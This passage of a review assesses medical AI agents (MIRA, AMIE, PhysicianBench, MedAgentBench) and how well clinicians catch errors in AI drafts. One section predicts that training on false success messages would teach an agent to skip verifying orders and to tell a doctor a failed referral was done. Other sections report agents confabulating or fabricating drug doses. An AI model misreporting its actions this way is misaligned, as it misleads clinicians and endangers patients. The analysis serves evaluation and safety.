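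Liu and colleagues also fault the agent for naming an urgent cardiology referral without ordering it. But the excerpt they print from its plan recommends a referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. As worded, the plan calls for waiting before ordering the referral. A checkpoint that searches the server for a referral can't distinguish a missed order from one the plan defers, unless the people who wrote the checkpoint foresaw that case.

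The false diagnosis is the more serious problem, and a working server would not prevent it. The agent had been shown the correct fact a few steps earlier. No physician reads the plan before a *PhysicianBench* run ends, and Liu and colleagues leave tests of agents working alongside physicians for later versions.

### Noticing the wrong patient

In both benchmarks, the instruction gives the patient's identifier and the agent has to copy it into each request. Chen and colleagues' graders check the identifier in new orders, which catches an agent that files a potassium order in someone else's chart. However, the record and the instruction always agree about who the patient is. In hospitals they sometimes disagree, for example when a clerk has opened the wrong chart or a laboratory result carries another patient's name.

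*Clinical Agents Don't Care* tests whether agents notice when patient identities don't match. It builds a record system from real emergency department data and tells agents to copy diagnosis codes from visit headings into patients' records. An agent that only follows instructions will copy every code correctly and put another patient's diagnosis in the chart. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Klang and colleagues (2026) as finding that clinical agents do act without noticing such errors.

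The instructions for version 2 of *MedAgentBench* tell the agent that everything it needs is in the record and add, "Do not ask any clarifying questions to the user." This makes sense in a benchmark where nobody is there to reply. In a hospital, the same instruction would push an agent to file an order or entry when a careful clerk would stop and ask.

People also overlook mismatched identifiers. In the two examples Chen and colleagues use to explain ambiguous instructions, the instruction names one patient and the agent's plan names another. Each figure probably combines two versions of the same task, since nothing else suggests that the agent mixed up its patients. But a grader that judged only the medical reasoning would pass both plans.

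### What an agent would learn from false success messages

Developers increasingly use the same tasks for testing and training. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) packages 30 medical benchmarks, each with a reward function, and eight have separate training tasks. A shortcut that does little harm in a test can therefore shape an agent's behavior when the same task is used for training.

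Suppose a developer trains an agent with GRPO on the referral task, and the software reports success for every request that parses. In all eight attempts at one case, the agent sends the referral to an address that a real server would reject. A good grader gives all eight a reward of 0, and because the rewards are equal, the agent learns nothing from the case. With an accurate error message, it might have corrected the address in two of the eight attempts, and training would have reinforced both the right address and the habit of responding to errors.

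The agent would eventually learn the right address from other cases, as long as it sometimes used it, but it couldn't learn to recover from a rejection because it would never see one. Its first rejected order might come in a live hospital, after thousands of episodes in which every order seemed to go through. It could well ignore the error and tell the doctor that the referral was done.

The training would also discourage the agent from checking its orders. Searching for a new order uses up a turn and finds nothing. If the agent then orders the drug again, a grader should mark the duplicate as a mistake. Attempts without the check would score higher on average, so GRPO would make checking rarer, even though an agent in a hospital should look up its new orders.

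The problem is worse with a weaker grader, such as an LLM judge that reads the transcript. It will find the order followed by a success message, and may reward an order that no server would accept. Checking the software's log can correct a judge that hallucinates tool calls, but it doesn't help here because the log contains the false message too. The grader has to check the request against the server's rules, or look for the new entry on a server that carries out orders.

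These are predictions from how GRPO works. Testing them would require training one agent with false messages and another with truthful ones, then running both on a server that rejects some of their orders.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose an easy improvement. The benchmark doesn't carry out orders because it would have to restore the record afterwards. But a rejected order changes nothing, so the software could pass the server's rejections on to agents without a reset. Agents would then see real errors, though they still wouldn't find accepted orders in the record.

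Even a server that accurately reports whether it accepted an entry can't check whether the entry is correct. If developers reward an agent for each accepted entry, it learns only to write entries the server will accept. To reward a correct blood pressure, the grader needs the value the clinician measured.

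## MIRA, an agent that questions patients and acts through the record system

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) questions patients and places orders, whereas Google's agent places no orders and the agents in *PhysicianBench* have no patient to question. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA on 574 emergency cases and found that it diagnosed more accurately than two groups of physicians.

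The MIRA paper describes no training for the task. MIRA is GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, with tools and written instructions that begin by calling it "a medical superintelligence". A second general-purpose OpenAI model, o1-preview, does the planning. MIRA's mistakes therefore come from these models, the instructions and the design of the tools, not from a reward for this task.

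### Old records and a patient made from them

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis (148 cases); cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (129); pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung (90); diverticulitis (54); pancreatitis (52); urinary tract infection (49); pneumonia (29); or pancreatic cancer (23). The team kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis agreed with the one at discharge, which excluded people whom emergency doctors had initially misdiagnosed.

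The patient simulator answers from the history in the discharge summary, which was written after the hospital stay, and the list of drugs the patient took at home. If MIRA asks about a symptom that the history doesn't mention, the simulator denies having it. The real patient may have had the symptom without anyone recording it, so MIRA can rely on a false denial.

MIRA has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options, nearly all of which are entries in a searchable catalogue of procedures. It can also choose among 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests, 176 microbiology tests and many kinds of scan. When the model orders a test, the software lets it pick only valid options, so the model can't invent a code but can still pick the wrong one.

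MIRA sends its requests to a FHIR server in a sandbox with no connection to a hospital. Unlike the server in *MedAgentBench*, this server carries out write requests. It returns results from the patient's real record and lists any test that the Boston doctors never ran as unavailable. Treatment has no effect, because the case ends when MIRA admits the patient.

### From a cough to an antibiotic order

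Kather (2026), in the supplement to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, outlines a pneumonia case. Together with MIRA's instructions, it shows how talk and tool calls alternate:

1. MIRA learns the patient's main complaint and asks about it, one or two questions at a time.
2. It calls the planning tool, which reads the conversation and lists the next requests.
3. It requests the physical examination, and the software returns the findings from the old record.
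4. It orders blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal limit of 10. Three other values it asked for are unavailable.
5. It orders a chest CT and tells the radiologist about the cough, breathlessness, fever and weak breath sounds. The report describes a dense patch in the left upper lung.
6. It plans again, then orders two antibiotics and the patient's usual drugs.
7. It explains the plan to the patient, files the diagnosis and admits them.

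A drug order has to follow a fixed form. The planning instructions give this example, slightly condensed here:

`Ceftriaxone | text: "1 g IV every 24 hours" | value: 1 | unit: g | frequency: 1 | period: 24 h | route: Intravenous`

The dose appears twice, in words for people and in separate fields for software. No clinician looks at either version before the order goes through.

### Correct diagnoses

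MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed only 2 of 148 appendicitis cases, but correctly diagnosed 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary tract infections.

Physicians worked through 311 of the cases, using the same patient simulator and equivalent tools.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians, 7 to 11 years in practice | 78.1% |
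| Four residents and two board-certified specialists | 71.1% |

MIRA was right in 48 cases that the board-certified group got wrong, and the reverse happened in 18. The overall difference is very unlikely to be chance, but MIRA's results don't differ significantly from this group's on any single disease after correction for eight comparisons. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* lists pancreatic cancer and pneumonia as conditions where MIRA did better. Against the board-certified group, MIRA tied on pancreatic cancer, and its lead on pneumonia (eight cases to three) could be chance.

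### Errors in the orders

A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's drug orders for 56 patients, covering both new drugs and those taken at home.

| Part of the order | Wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Route, such as oral or intravenous | 15 | 3.2% |
| Numeric dose | 11 | 2.4% |
| Unit of the dose | 8 | 1.7% |
| Frequency | 4 | 0.9% |
| Period | 2 | 0.4% |
| Unit of the period | 1 | 0.2% |
| Dosing instructions in words | 1 | 0.2% |

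These rates are low per order, but each patient had about eight orders, so there was about one wrong numeric dose for every five patients. The reviewer faulted 11 numeric doses and only one set of written instructions, so at least ten orders had a wrong numeric dose but correct written instructions. A doctor who reads the written instructions will approve such an order, while pharmacy software may act on the numeric dose.

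One patient's list of home drugs, which Kather prints without the drug names, shows how this can happen. For one drug, the text gives 6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening and 4 mg at bedtime, but the fields show 6 mg once a day. Even a better model would still have to use the same form, which has room for only one dose per entry. The form also has no field for "as needed", so a constipation remedy for occasional use appears as a daily drug.

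MIRA recorded 95.2% of the drugs on the patients' home medication lists, and 88.0% with every documented detail matching. Some mismatches arose because the list gave no dose or frequency and MIRA supplied a plausible one. Kather doesn't regard these as necessarily wrong, since the reference was incomplete. But an entry for a home drug records what the patient already takes, so if neither the patient nor the record gave the dose, the agent has fabricated it. The instruction to supply all required parameters of every action encourages this. MIRA handled another drug in the same printed list better, leaving the frequency field empty and writing that the frequency was still to be confirmed.

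The reviewer also checked the 56 patients' treatment for six kinds of danger and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts, doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, unsafe opioid orders or risky combinations of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. This is reassuring, but a sample this small would miss a problem affecting one patient in 20 about 6% of the time. The allergy result is weaker than it seems, because the reviewer could rate a case "likely safe" when nothing contradicted the order, so an allergy missing from the case material would go unnoticed.

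The sixth check, for duplicate treatment, flagged three patients. One had two orders for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Another got two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, which doctors do combine at first, but the order gave no stop date for the enoxaparin. A third, who had diabetes and dangerously high potassium, got insulin with sugar in addition to the usual insulin, without a clear explanation in the order. Ferber and colleagues report that the reviewer found all three treatments reasonable and only the instructions lacking. Kather adds that ward staff would normally clarify when to stop the enoxaparin.

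Many of the procedures MIRA requested had no match in the real record. In the 311 shared cases, only half of its requests for pancreatitis patients matched a procedure the patient had, and for pulmonary embolism about 8% did. The board-certified physicians had similar rates, 53% and 5%. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the Boston doctors' choices aren't the only correct ones. But on a live system, each request could start preparations for a procedure.

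### One in five guideline checks failed

An LLM judge compared the drug orders with treatment guidelines. A physician who repeated 256 of its judgements agreed with 94.5% of them.

| Treatment | Patients | MIRA | Board-certified physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller for appendicitis | 38 | 92% | 24% |
| Antibiotic for appendicitis | 38 | 55% | 13% |
| Antibiotic for cholecystitis | 34 | 71% | 82% |
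| Antibiotic for urinary tract infection | 23 | 78% | 22% |
| Antibiotic for pneumonia | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Intravenous fluid for pancreatitis | 32 | 97% | 53% |
| Blood thinner for pulmonary embolism | 38 | 97% | 87% |

MIRA failed 92 of the 495 checks in this comparison (19%), and its antibiotic orders for appendicitis failed nearly half the time. Ferber and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they conclude that a "small but non-zero fraction" of patients would have received care that departs from best practice. The comparison also covers only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly, so it leaves out anyone treated for the wrong disease. However, the judge marks a drug as wrong if the guideline doesn't mention it, so some of these failures may be harmless.

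### Did the physicians get a fair test?

The physicians' guideline scores probably understate how well they treat real patients. Experienced doctors don't leave three out of four patients with appendicitis without adequate pain relief. Many of them probably didn't fill in a complete drug chart for a patient who didn't exist.

MIRA had detailed instructions for filling it in. They tell it to cover painkillers, antibiotics and supportive measures, which were among the categories the judge scored. They also forbid shorthand such as "all pre-existing medication" and require a full list. Physicians often used such shorthand. Even when the team counted "continue home medications" as a complete list, the board-certified group recorded only 12.5% of home drugs. Kather attributes this to the way emergency departments divide the work, and warns against reading it as proof that the AI is clinically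 superior.

The interface may also partly explain why the physicians diagnosed less accurately than MIRA. They had to select blood tests individually from checkboxes, because the team had removed the usual panels that order a group of tests at once. A language model can list 30 tests in one request with no extra effort. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the real records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3% and so had fewer results to base their diagnoses on.

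Ferber and colleagues reply that everyone had access to the same information, and that an unusually coherent simulated patient would help the physicians as much as MIRA. When they checked the simulator, it gave consistent answers to 99.4% of 622 rephrased questions and never revealed the diagnosis early in 933 conversations. This is a good answer to the worry that the simulator favoured MIRA, but it doesn't address the clicking. The check also doesn't show that the simulator behaves like a frightened or confused patient, because it compares the simulator's answers with the note.

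Every patient in the main test was ill enough to be admitted, so the team built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism that included patients who didn't need admission. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and 9 of the 42 who didn't. These cases came from only 20 templates and don't test whether MIRA can recognise a disease outside its list of eight.

In another test, the team changed how the simulated patient behaved or spoke. Accuracy on 80 cases fell from 94% to 84% when the patient claimed a different sex, and by 1 to 8 points in the other variations, which included anxious patients and French or German speakers. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the team describes the performance as stable. But accuracy fell in all six variations, and a test with 80 cases could easily miss a real drop.

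The team also can't rule out that GPT-4o was trained on some of these records, so it suggests treating the results as a possible upper limit. However, The Decoder points out that MIRA's base models are already outdated, and newer ones might make fewer of these errors.

### What live use would need

Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrow, frequent tasks under explicit physician review, such as listing the drugs a patient takes at home, putting together blood tests or drafting requests to other departments. They don't propose letting MIRA run an emergency department, although their title includes the word "autonomous". They also call for patient-level safeguards, continuous monitoring and prospective studies in real hospitals. In a comment published by his institute in Dresden, EKFZ for Digital Health, Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which takes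 over routine work.

Kather's supplement describes a possible arrangement in which every order stays pending until a physician has reviewed it, made any necessary edits and approved it. A second agent could check drugs against official product information. Simple software could also block repeat orders for a set time, which would probably have stopped the duplicate ondansetron order.

Outside experts are at least as cautious. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* stresses that safety and effectiveness still need to be shown in real hospitals and clinics. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a pharmacy editorial about medical agents, accepts supervised use in selected workflows but rejects independent prescribing. It calls for pharmacist oversight, testing at each site, traceable decisions and clear accountability.

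Physician approval would catch few of MIRA's mismatched doses if the approval screen showed only the written instructions, which were nearly always right. The screen would have to show the fields that the pharmacy's software will use. Before a physician reviews an order, ordinary code could also compare the written instructions with those fields and hold the order back if they disagree.

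## AMIE under physician oversight

Kather has only proposed that every order from MIRA wait for a physician, but Google researchers have tested a similar arrangement. Their agent is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's system for medical conversations. It interviews the patient and drafts a SOAP note and a message with the diagnosis and next steps. A physician then decides what to tell the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this version with actors playing patients. A different version later talked with real patients at a Boston clinic. Neither version wrote to a patient's real record.

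Google describes AMIE as a research system that needs more study before clinical use. The company has since begun work on an "AI co-clinician" (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), which could also work under a physician's authority.

### No advice during the conversation

The law generally reserves diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals. Physicians often oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves. Vedadi and colleagues modelled their design on this practice.

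During the interview, AMIE must not give individual medical advice. The team defines this as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation for the patient's care, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. *ResidencyRL* discourages a similar disclosure with a penalty during training. AMIE instead relies on written instructions and a second model, the guardrail agent, which checks each message before the patient sees it. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it rewrites the message, making up to three attempts.

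To test this check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed on 80% of them, which shows that the boundary is vague. One borderline remark from the later study was that a more detailed log of a patient's blood pressure readings would be helpful. The guardrail agent's model was 96% accurate when measured against labels from the two students who agreed most.

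The rule has no stated exception for emergencies, and telling someone to go to hospital is a recommendation for care. A patient who needs to go immediately may therefore have to wait for a physician to open the case. The same danger arose in Google's example of the woman with swollen lips.

### From the interview to the note

AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, with separate instructions for each role. A dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases:

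1. It takes a general history, updating a summary of the patient before each reply.
2. It drafts a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that could distinguish between them.
3. It summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct or add to the summary, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

A third agent then writes the SOAP note. It first fills in the subjective and objective sections from the transcript, then uses those sections and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts the message to the patient from all of this material.

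The software divides the first two sections into fixed fields, including drug history, allergies and vital signs. If the transcript has nothing for a field, the agent must enter "N/A". This lets the agent record that a medical history is missing instead of inventing one, as the untrained model in *ResidencyRL* did for the stroke patient. A physician who sees "N/A" under allergies also knows that the information is missing. But the symptoms share a few broad fields, so a symptom can be missing even when every field is filled.

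### The physician's screen

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, called the clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript on the left, the four parts of the SOAP note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything AMIE drafted, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. All ten wanted access to the transcript so they could check the agent's reasoning and decide what else to ask.

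Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician can review the case after the conversation instead of watching it live. The physician remains responsible for the decision.

### Sixty cases with three kinds of interviewer

The team chose the conditions for 60 cases. UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle half of these conditions independently. A laboratory that prepares simulated clinical examinations then wrote the cases. An actor played each case three times, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Like AMIE, the clinicians interviewed by text, followed the rule against giving advice, and wrote a note and a message.

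Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Other physicians, who could also see the correct answers, rated the results.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis, graded by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
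| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also asked about more of each case's ten red flags (64.2%) than the two groups of clinicians did (40.0% and 51.7%). Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten.

These results don't show that AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* cautions that the team designed the workflow for an AI system and that clinicians have no training in it. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go, so the rule against giving advice may have disrupted the way they work. Typing also favours a model that can easily write long, sympathetic replies.

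### Accurate notes with gaps

Raters scored AMIE's notes higher than the clinicians' notes on most measures. Fewer than 1% of the ratings for accuracy and for readability were negative. Completeness scored lower, and the subjective section was the least complete.

AMIE did worse than both groups of clinicians on the objective section, which it often left empty. The actors could report measurements such as temperature, pulse or blood pressure, as a patient with a home monitor might. In one printed case, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked for vital signs and got four.

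Vedadi and colleagues report a confabulation rate of 12.5% for AMIE, and misremembering rates of 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the physicians. They don't specify what these are percentages of. The 12.5% can't refer to the 60 cases, because that would be seven and a half cases. The rates don't suggest that AMIE invented more than the clinicians did.

One of the errors counted as confabulations is really an omission. AMIE's note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder, then used the absence of such pain as evidence against that diagnosis. A physician who read only the note would have found a sensible argument based on false information about the patient.

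The order in which AMIE writes the note makes such errors harder to spot. The team wanted AMIE to base the diagnosis on the findings it had already organized rather than on a fresh reading of the transcript. If the subjective section omits a symptom, the assessment may therefore omit it too. The two sections will then agree, giving the physician little reason to check the transcript.

### Frequent edits with little benefit

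Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections. They made such changes to half of AMIE's plans, often to add tests or more urgent care, and also shortened its long notes. They edited the subjective and objective sections least, but the number of edits doesn't show whether the patient's history needed fewer corrections or the physicians checked it less closely.

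The edits to AMIE's notes improved the quality of the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 cases. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean, as Vedadi and colleagues suggest. AMIE's first diagnosis was usually right, so an edit had more chances to make it worse than to improve it.

Physicians' edits to AMIE's plans tended to make the follow-up recommendations better but the choice of tests worse. Raters judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases, and they rated the overall result as poor or worse in 20%.

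Vedadi and colleagues argue that this understates what review could achieve. The physicians had no training in the task, and nobody told them whether the patient was in an emergency department or a family practice. They and the raters may have imagined different settings and different readers for the note. Their argument is plausible, and a study of 60 cases could also miss the rare dangerous plan that makes review worthwhile. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a physician's review makes AMIE's diagnoses more accurate, although the review clearly makes a licensed person responsible for them.

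Physicians spent slightly longer reviewing AMIE's cases than the others, probably because its notes were longer, but about 40% less time than physicians had spent on complete text consultations in an earlier study. Four of the 60 cases ended without the physician sending AMIE's message. If each of these led to a full consultation, the average time per case would be 0.60 + 4/60, or about 67% of a full text consultation, a saving of a third. The saving would be smaller compared with spoken consultations if those are faster than typed ones. In interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once.

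### One hundred patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Two didn't attend their appointments, so the analysis covers 98.

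This version ran on newer models and didn't follow the rule against advice. At the end of the conversation, it told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. It also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers kept the plan from patients and clinicians.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, ready to stop it for four reasons: danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, possible clinical harm, or the patient's request. No supervisor stopped a conversation, but they spoke up in three cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another, clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

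The study had no stops in 100 conversations, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that stops are very rare. If 3% of conversations needed a stop, a study of this size would still have none about 5% of the time. The patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, so it couldn't show whether AMIE recognises a real emergency.

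Three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the record eight weeks later. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients and ranked it first for 55. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could read both AMIE's transcript and the patient's record, and could examine the patient, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do alone.

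### How clinicians used the summary

The clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and AMIE's summary of it before the appointment. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff emailed them. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they reported that they hadn't had a chance to review the transcript or summary. The other 44 surveys, which cover fewer than half of the visits, suggest that the clinician had seen the material.

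In those 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases. In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what AMIE had collected. Supervisors warned that clinicians might rely too much on AMIE or fixate on its first suggestion.

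Brodeur and colleagues designed the study to test feasibility and safety under supervision. It had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show that AMIE improved care. The raters graded the conversations, diagnoses and plans, but not the summaries, so the study also can't show how often a summary left something out. Because a second physician watched each conversation from start to finish, the study didn't test whether reviewing a case afterwards is safe enough or saves time.

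### What a transcript can't show

AMIE's design has a clear advantage over letting an agent both interview and treat patients, because a physician sees a wrong diagnosis or a dangerous plan before it reaches the patient. But omissions are much harder to notice, because the physician knows the patient only through the agent's interview and note.

Vedadi and colleagues address this by putting the transcript next to the note. In the gallbladder case, a physician who read the transcript could have found the pain that the note left out. The team reports that physicians consistently corrected confabulations, but not how many they missed. It measured the total time for each review but did not report how much of that time physicians spent on the transcript. In the Boston surveys, one question covered the transcript and the summary together, so the 44 clinicians who saw at least one of them may have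 read only the summary.

The transcript is much less help when the agent never asked a relevant question. In one printed case, an actor plays a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. AMIE asks about her meals, medications and family history. When it summarises the conversation and asks whether she has anything to add, she says it hasn't asked about something that worries her. She has vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. AMIE makes the bleeding central to its assessment and recommends an urgent endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. The reviewing physician adds a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returns.

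AMIE's invitation to correct the summary worked here, but the actors were told to raise concerns, and a real patient might not realise that the detail matters. If the patient had stayed silent, the note would have matched the transcript, and the physician would have had to think of the question unprompted. In another printed version of this case, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked directly about blood in her stool or vomit. The patient then reported both the coffee-ground vomit and black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding.

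The simulated cases provide some reassurance, because raters who knew the facts of each case judged that AMIE had gathered too little information for a decision in at most 4 of the 60. In Boston, clinicians also met the patient afterwards and could ask about anything AMIE had missed. Under asynchronous oversight, they can do so only if they request a follow-up, and for that they need some reason to suspect that information is missing.

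Developers could have the software highlight anything the patient mentioned that is missing from the note, so a physician would not have to compare the conversation and the note line by line. The screen could also list important questions about the patient's main complaint that AMIE never asked. For the woman with stomach pain, the physician would have seen "blood in vomit or stool: not asked" and known what to find out before sending any message.

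## What clinicians correct and miss in AI drafts

Hospitals use AI to draft discharge summaries, visit notes and replies to patients. They usually rely on a clinician to read each draft before signing or sending it. This review protects patients only if clinicians find the mistakes, and several studies have tested whether they do.

### Discharge summaries at a Stanford unit

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors. MedAgentBrief, a tool built at Stanford, drafts the summary's account of the stay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the tool writes a first version from the admission note and the last progress note. It then works through the other progress notes in date order, adding what matters and tagging each new statement with its source note. Finally, it checks for claims that the notes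 don't support and turns the tags into citations.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit in 2025. Every morning, the unit's 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital patients) received a new draft for each patient by email and could ignore it. The tool wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and the doctors used its text for 57% of those discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

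The doctors gave feedback on 100 of the summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that, even if nobody edited them, 88 had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. The summary likely to cause moderate harm recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course for the first infection, and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could conclude that the patient was still being treated for the first infection and stop the preventive drug too early. Independent reviewers, however, decided that this summary posed no risk.

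These figures come from doctors' ratings of drafts they chose to comment on, and the doctors had used 88 of the 100 drafts in their own summaries. The pilot's investigators write that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review", but the feedback could only include omissions that a doctor had identified, so the true number may well be higher. Researchers can find out what reviewers miss only if they know in advance where the errors are.

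### Errors planted in replies to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft to start from. Four of the drafts contained either a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected these problems before "sending" their replies.

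On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error. If the first range also describes individual drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. Hospitals should therefore be careful about using the amount of editing to measure how well clinicians check drafts.

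The experiment was small, and the physicians may have taken less care than they would with a real patient. It also doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. But more than one draft in five was faulty, so they had many chances to become suspicious.

### What three AI scribes got wrong

A scribe's note is harder to check than a short reply, because the clinician has to compare it with a conversation that is already over. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes.

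They used language models to do most of the checking. One model searched every note for errors and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two models then compared each of these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings survived, and because several can describe the same mistake, they amount to roughly 265 distinct errors. These are the six largest groups:

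| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medications missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The note gives half of the stated paracetamol dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice |
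| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A note on a telephone call contains examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still has to arrange an ECG, but the note records one as performed |

In one consultation about chest pain, the recording doesn't pick up the patient's answer to the question about allergies, but the note lists an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted the note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

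The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name, sex and date in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates from the count lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

The rate also depends on how strict the checking is. When Fox and colleagues had one of the checking models review a sample of the same findings again, with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contain an error, depending on the standard, so if a hospital compares two products by their published error rates, the difference may come from how each study defined an error.

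Asking clinicians to check the findings doesn't fully settle which standard is right. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But when the team mixed in findings that the models had rejected, the two clinicians also upheld all of those. Fox and colleagues point out that clinicians may tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. They work for Composo, a company that uses its own AI judge to evaluate such notes, but they have published their instructions and findings so that others can repeat the audit.

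According to Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier studies, compared with 23.1% in their own. Some of the gap comes from how omissions are counted. When Fox and colleagues count notes instead of errors, 15.4% of their notes have an omission, which is close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them.

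Clinicians may miss many errors in an ordinary read-through. In a scribe company's study of 385 consultations, cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer was deliberately more sensitive, so false alarms could explain some of the gap. If clinicians missed errors in scribe notes as often as Biro's physicians did in message drafts, about 21% of signed notes (0.313 × 0.666) would still contain one of the failures that Fox and colleagues counted. This estimate is rough because the Fox and Biro studies used different documents and defined errors differently.

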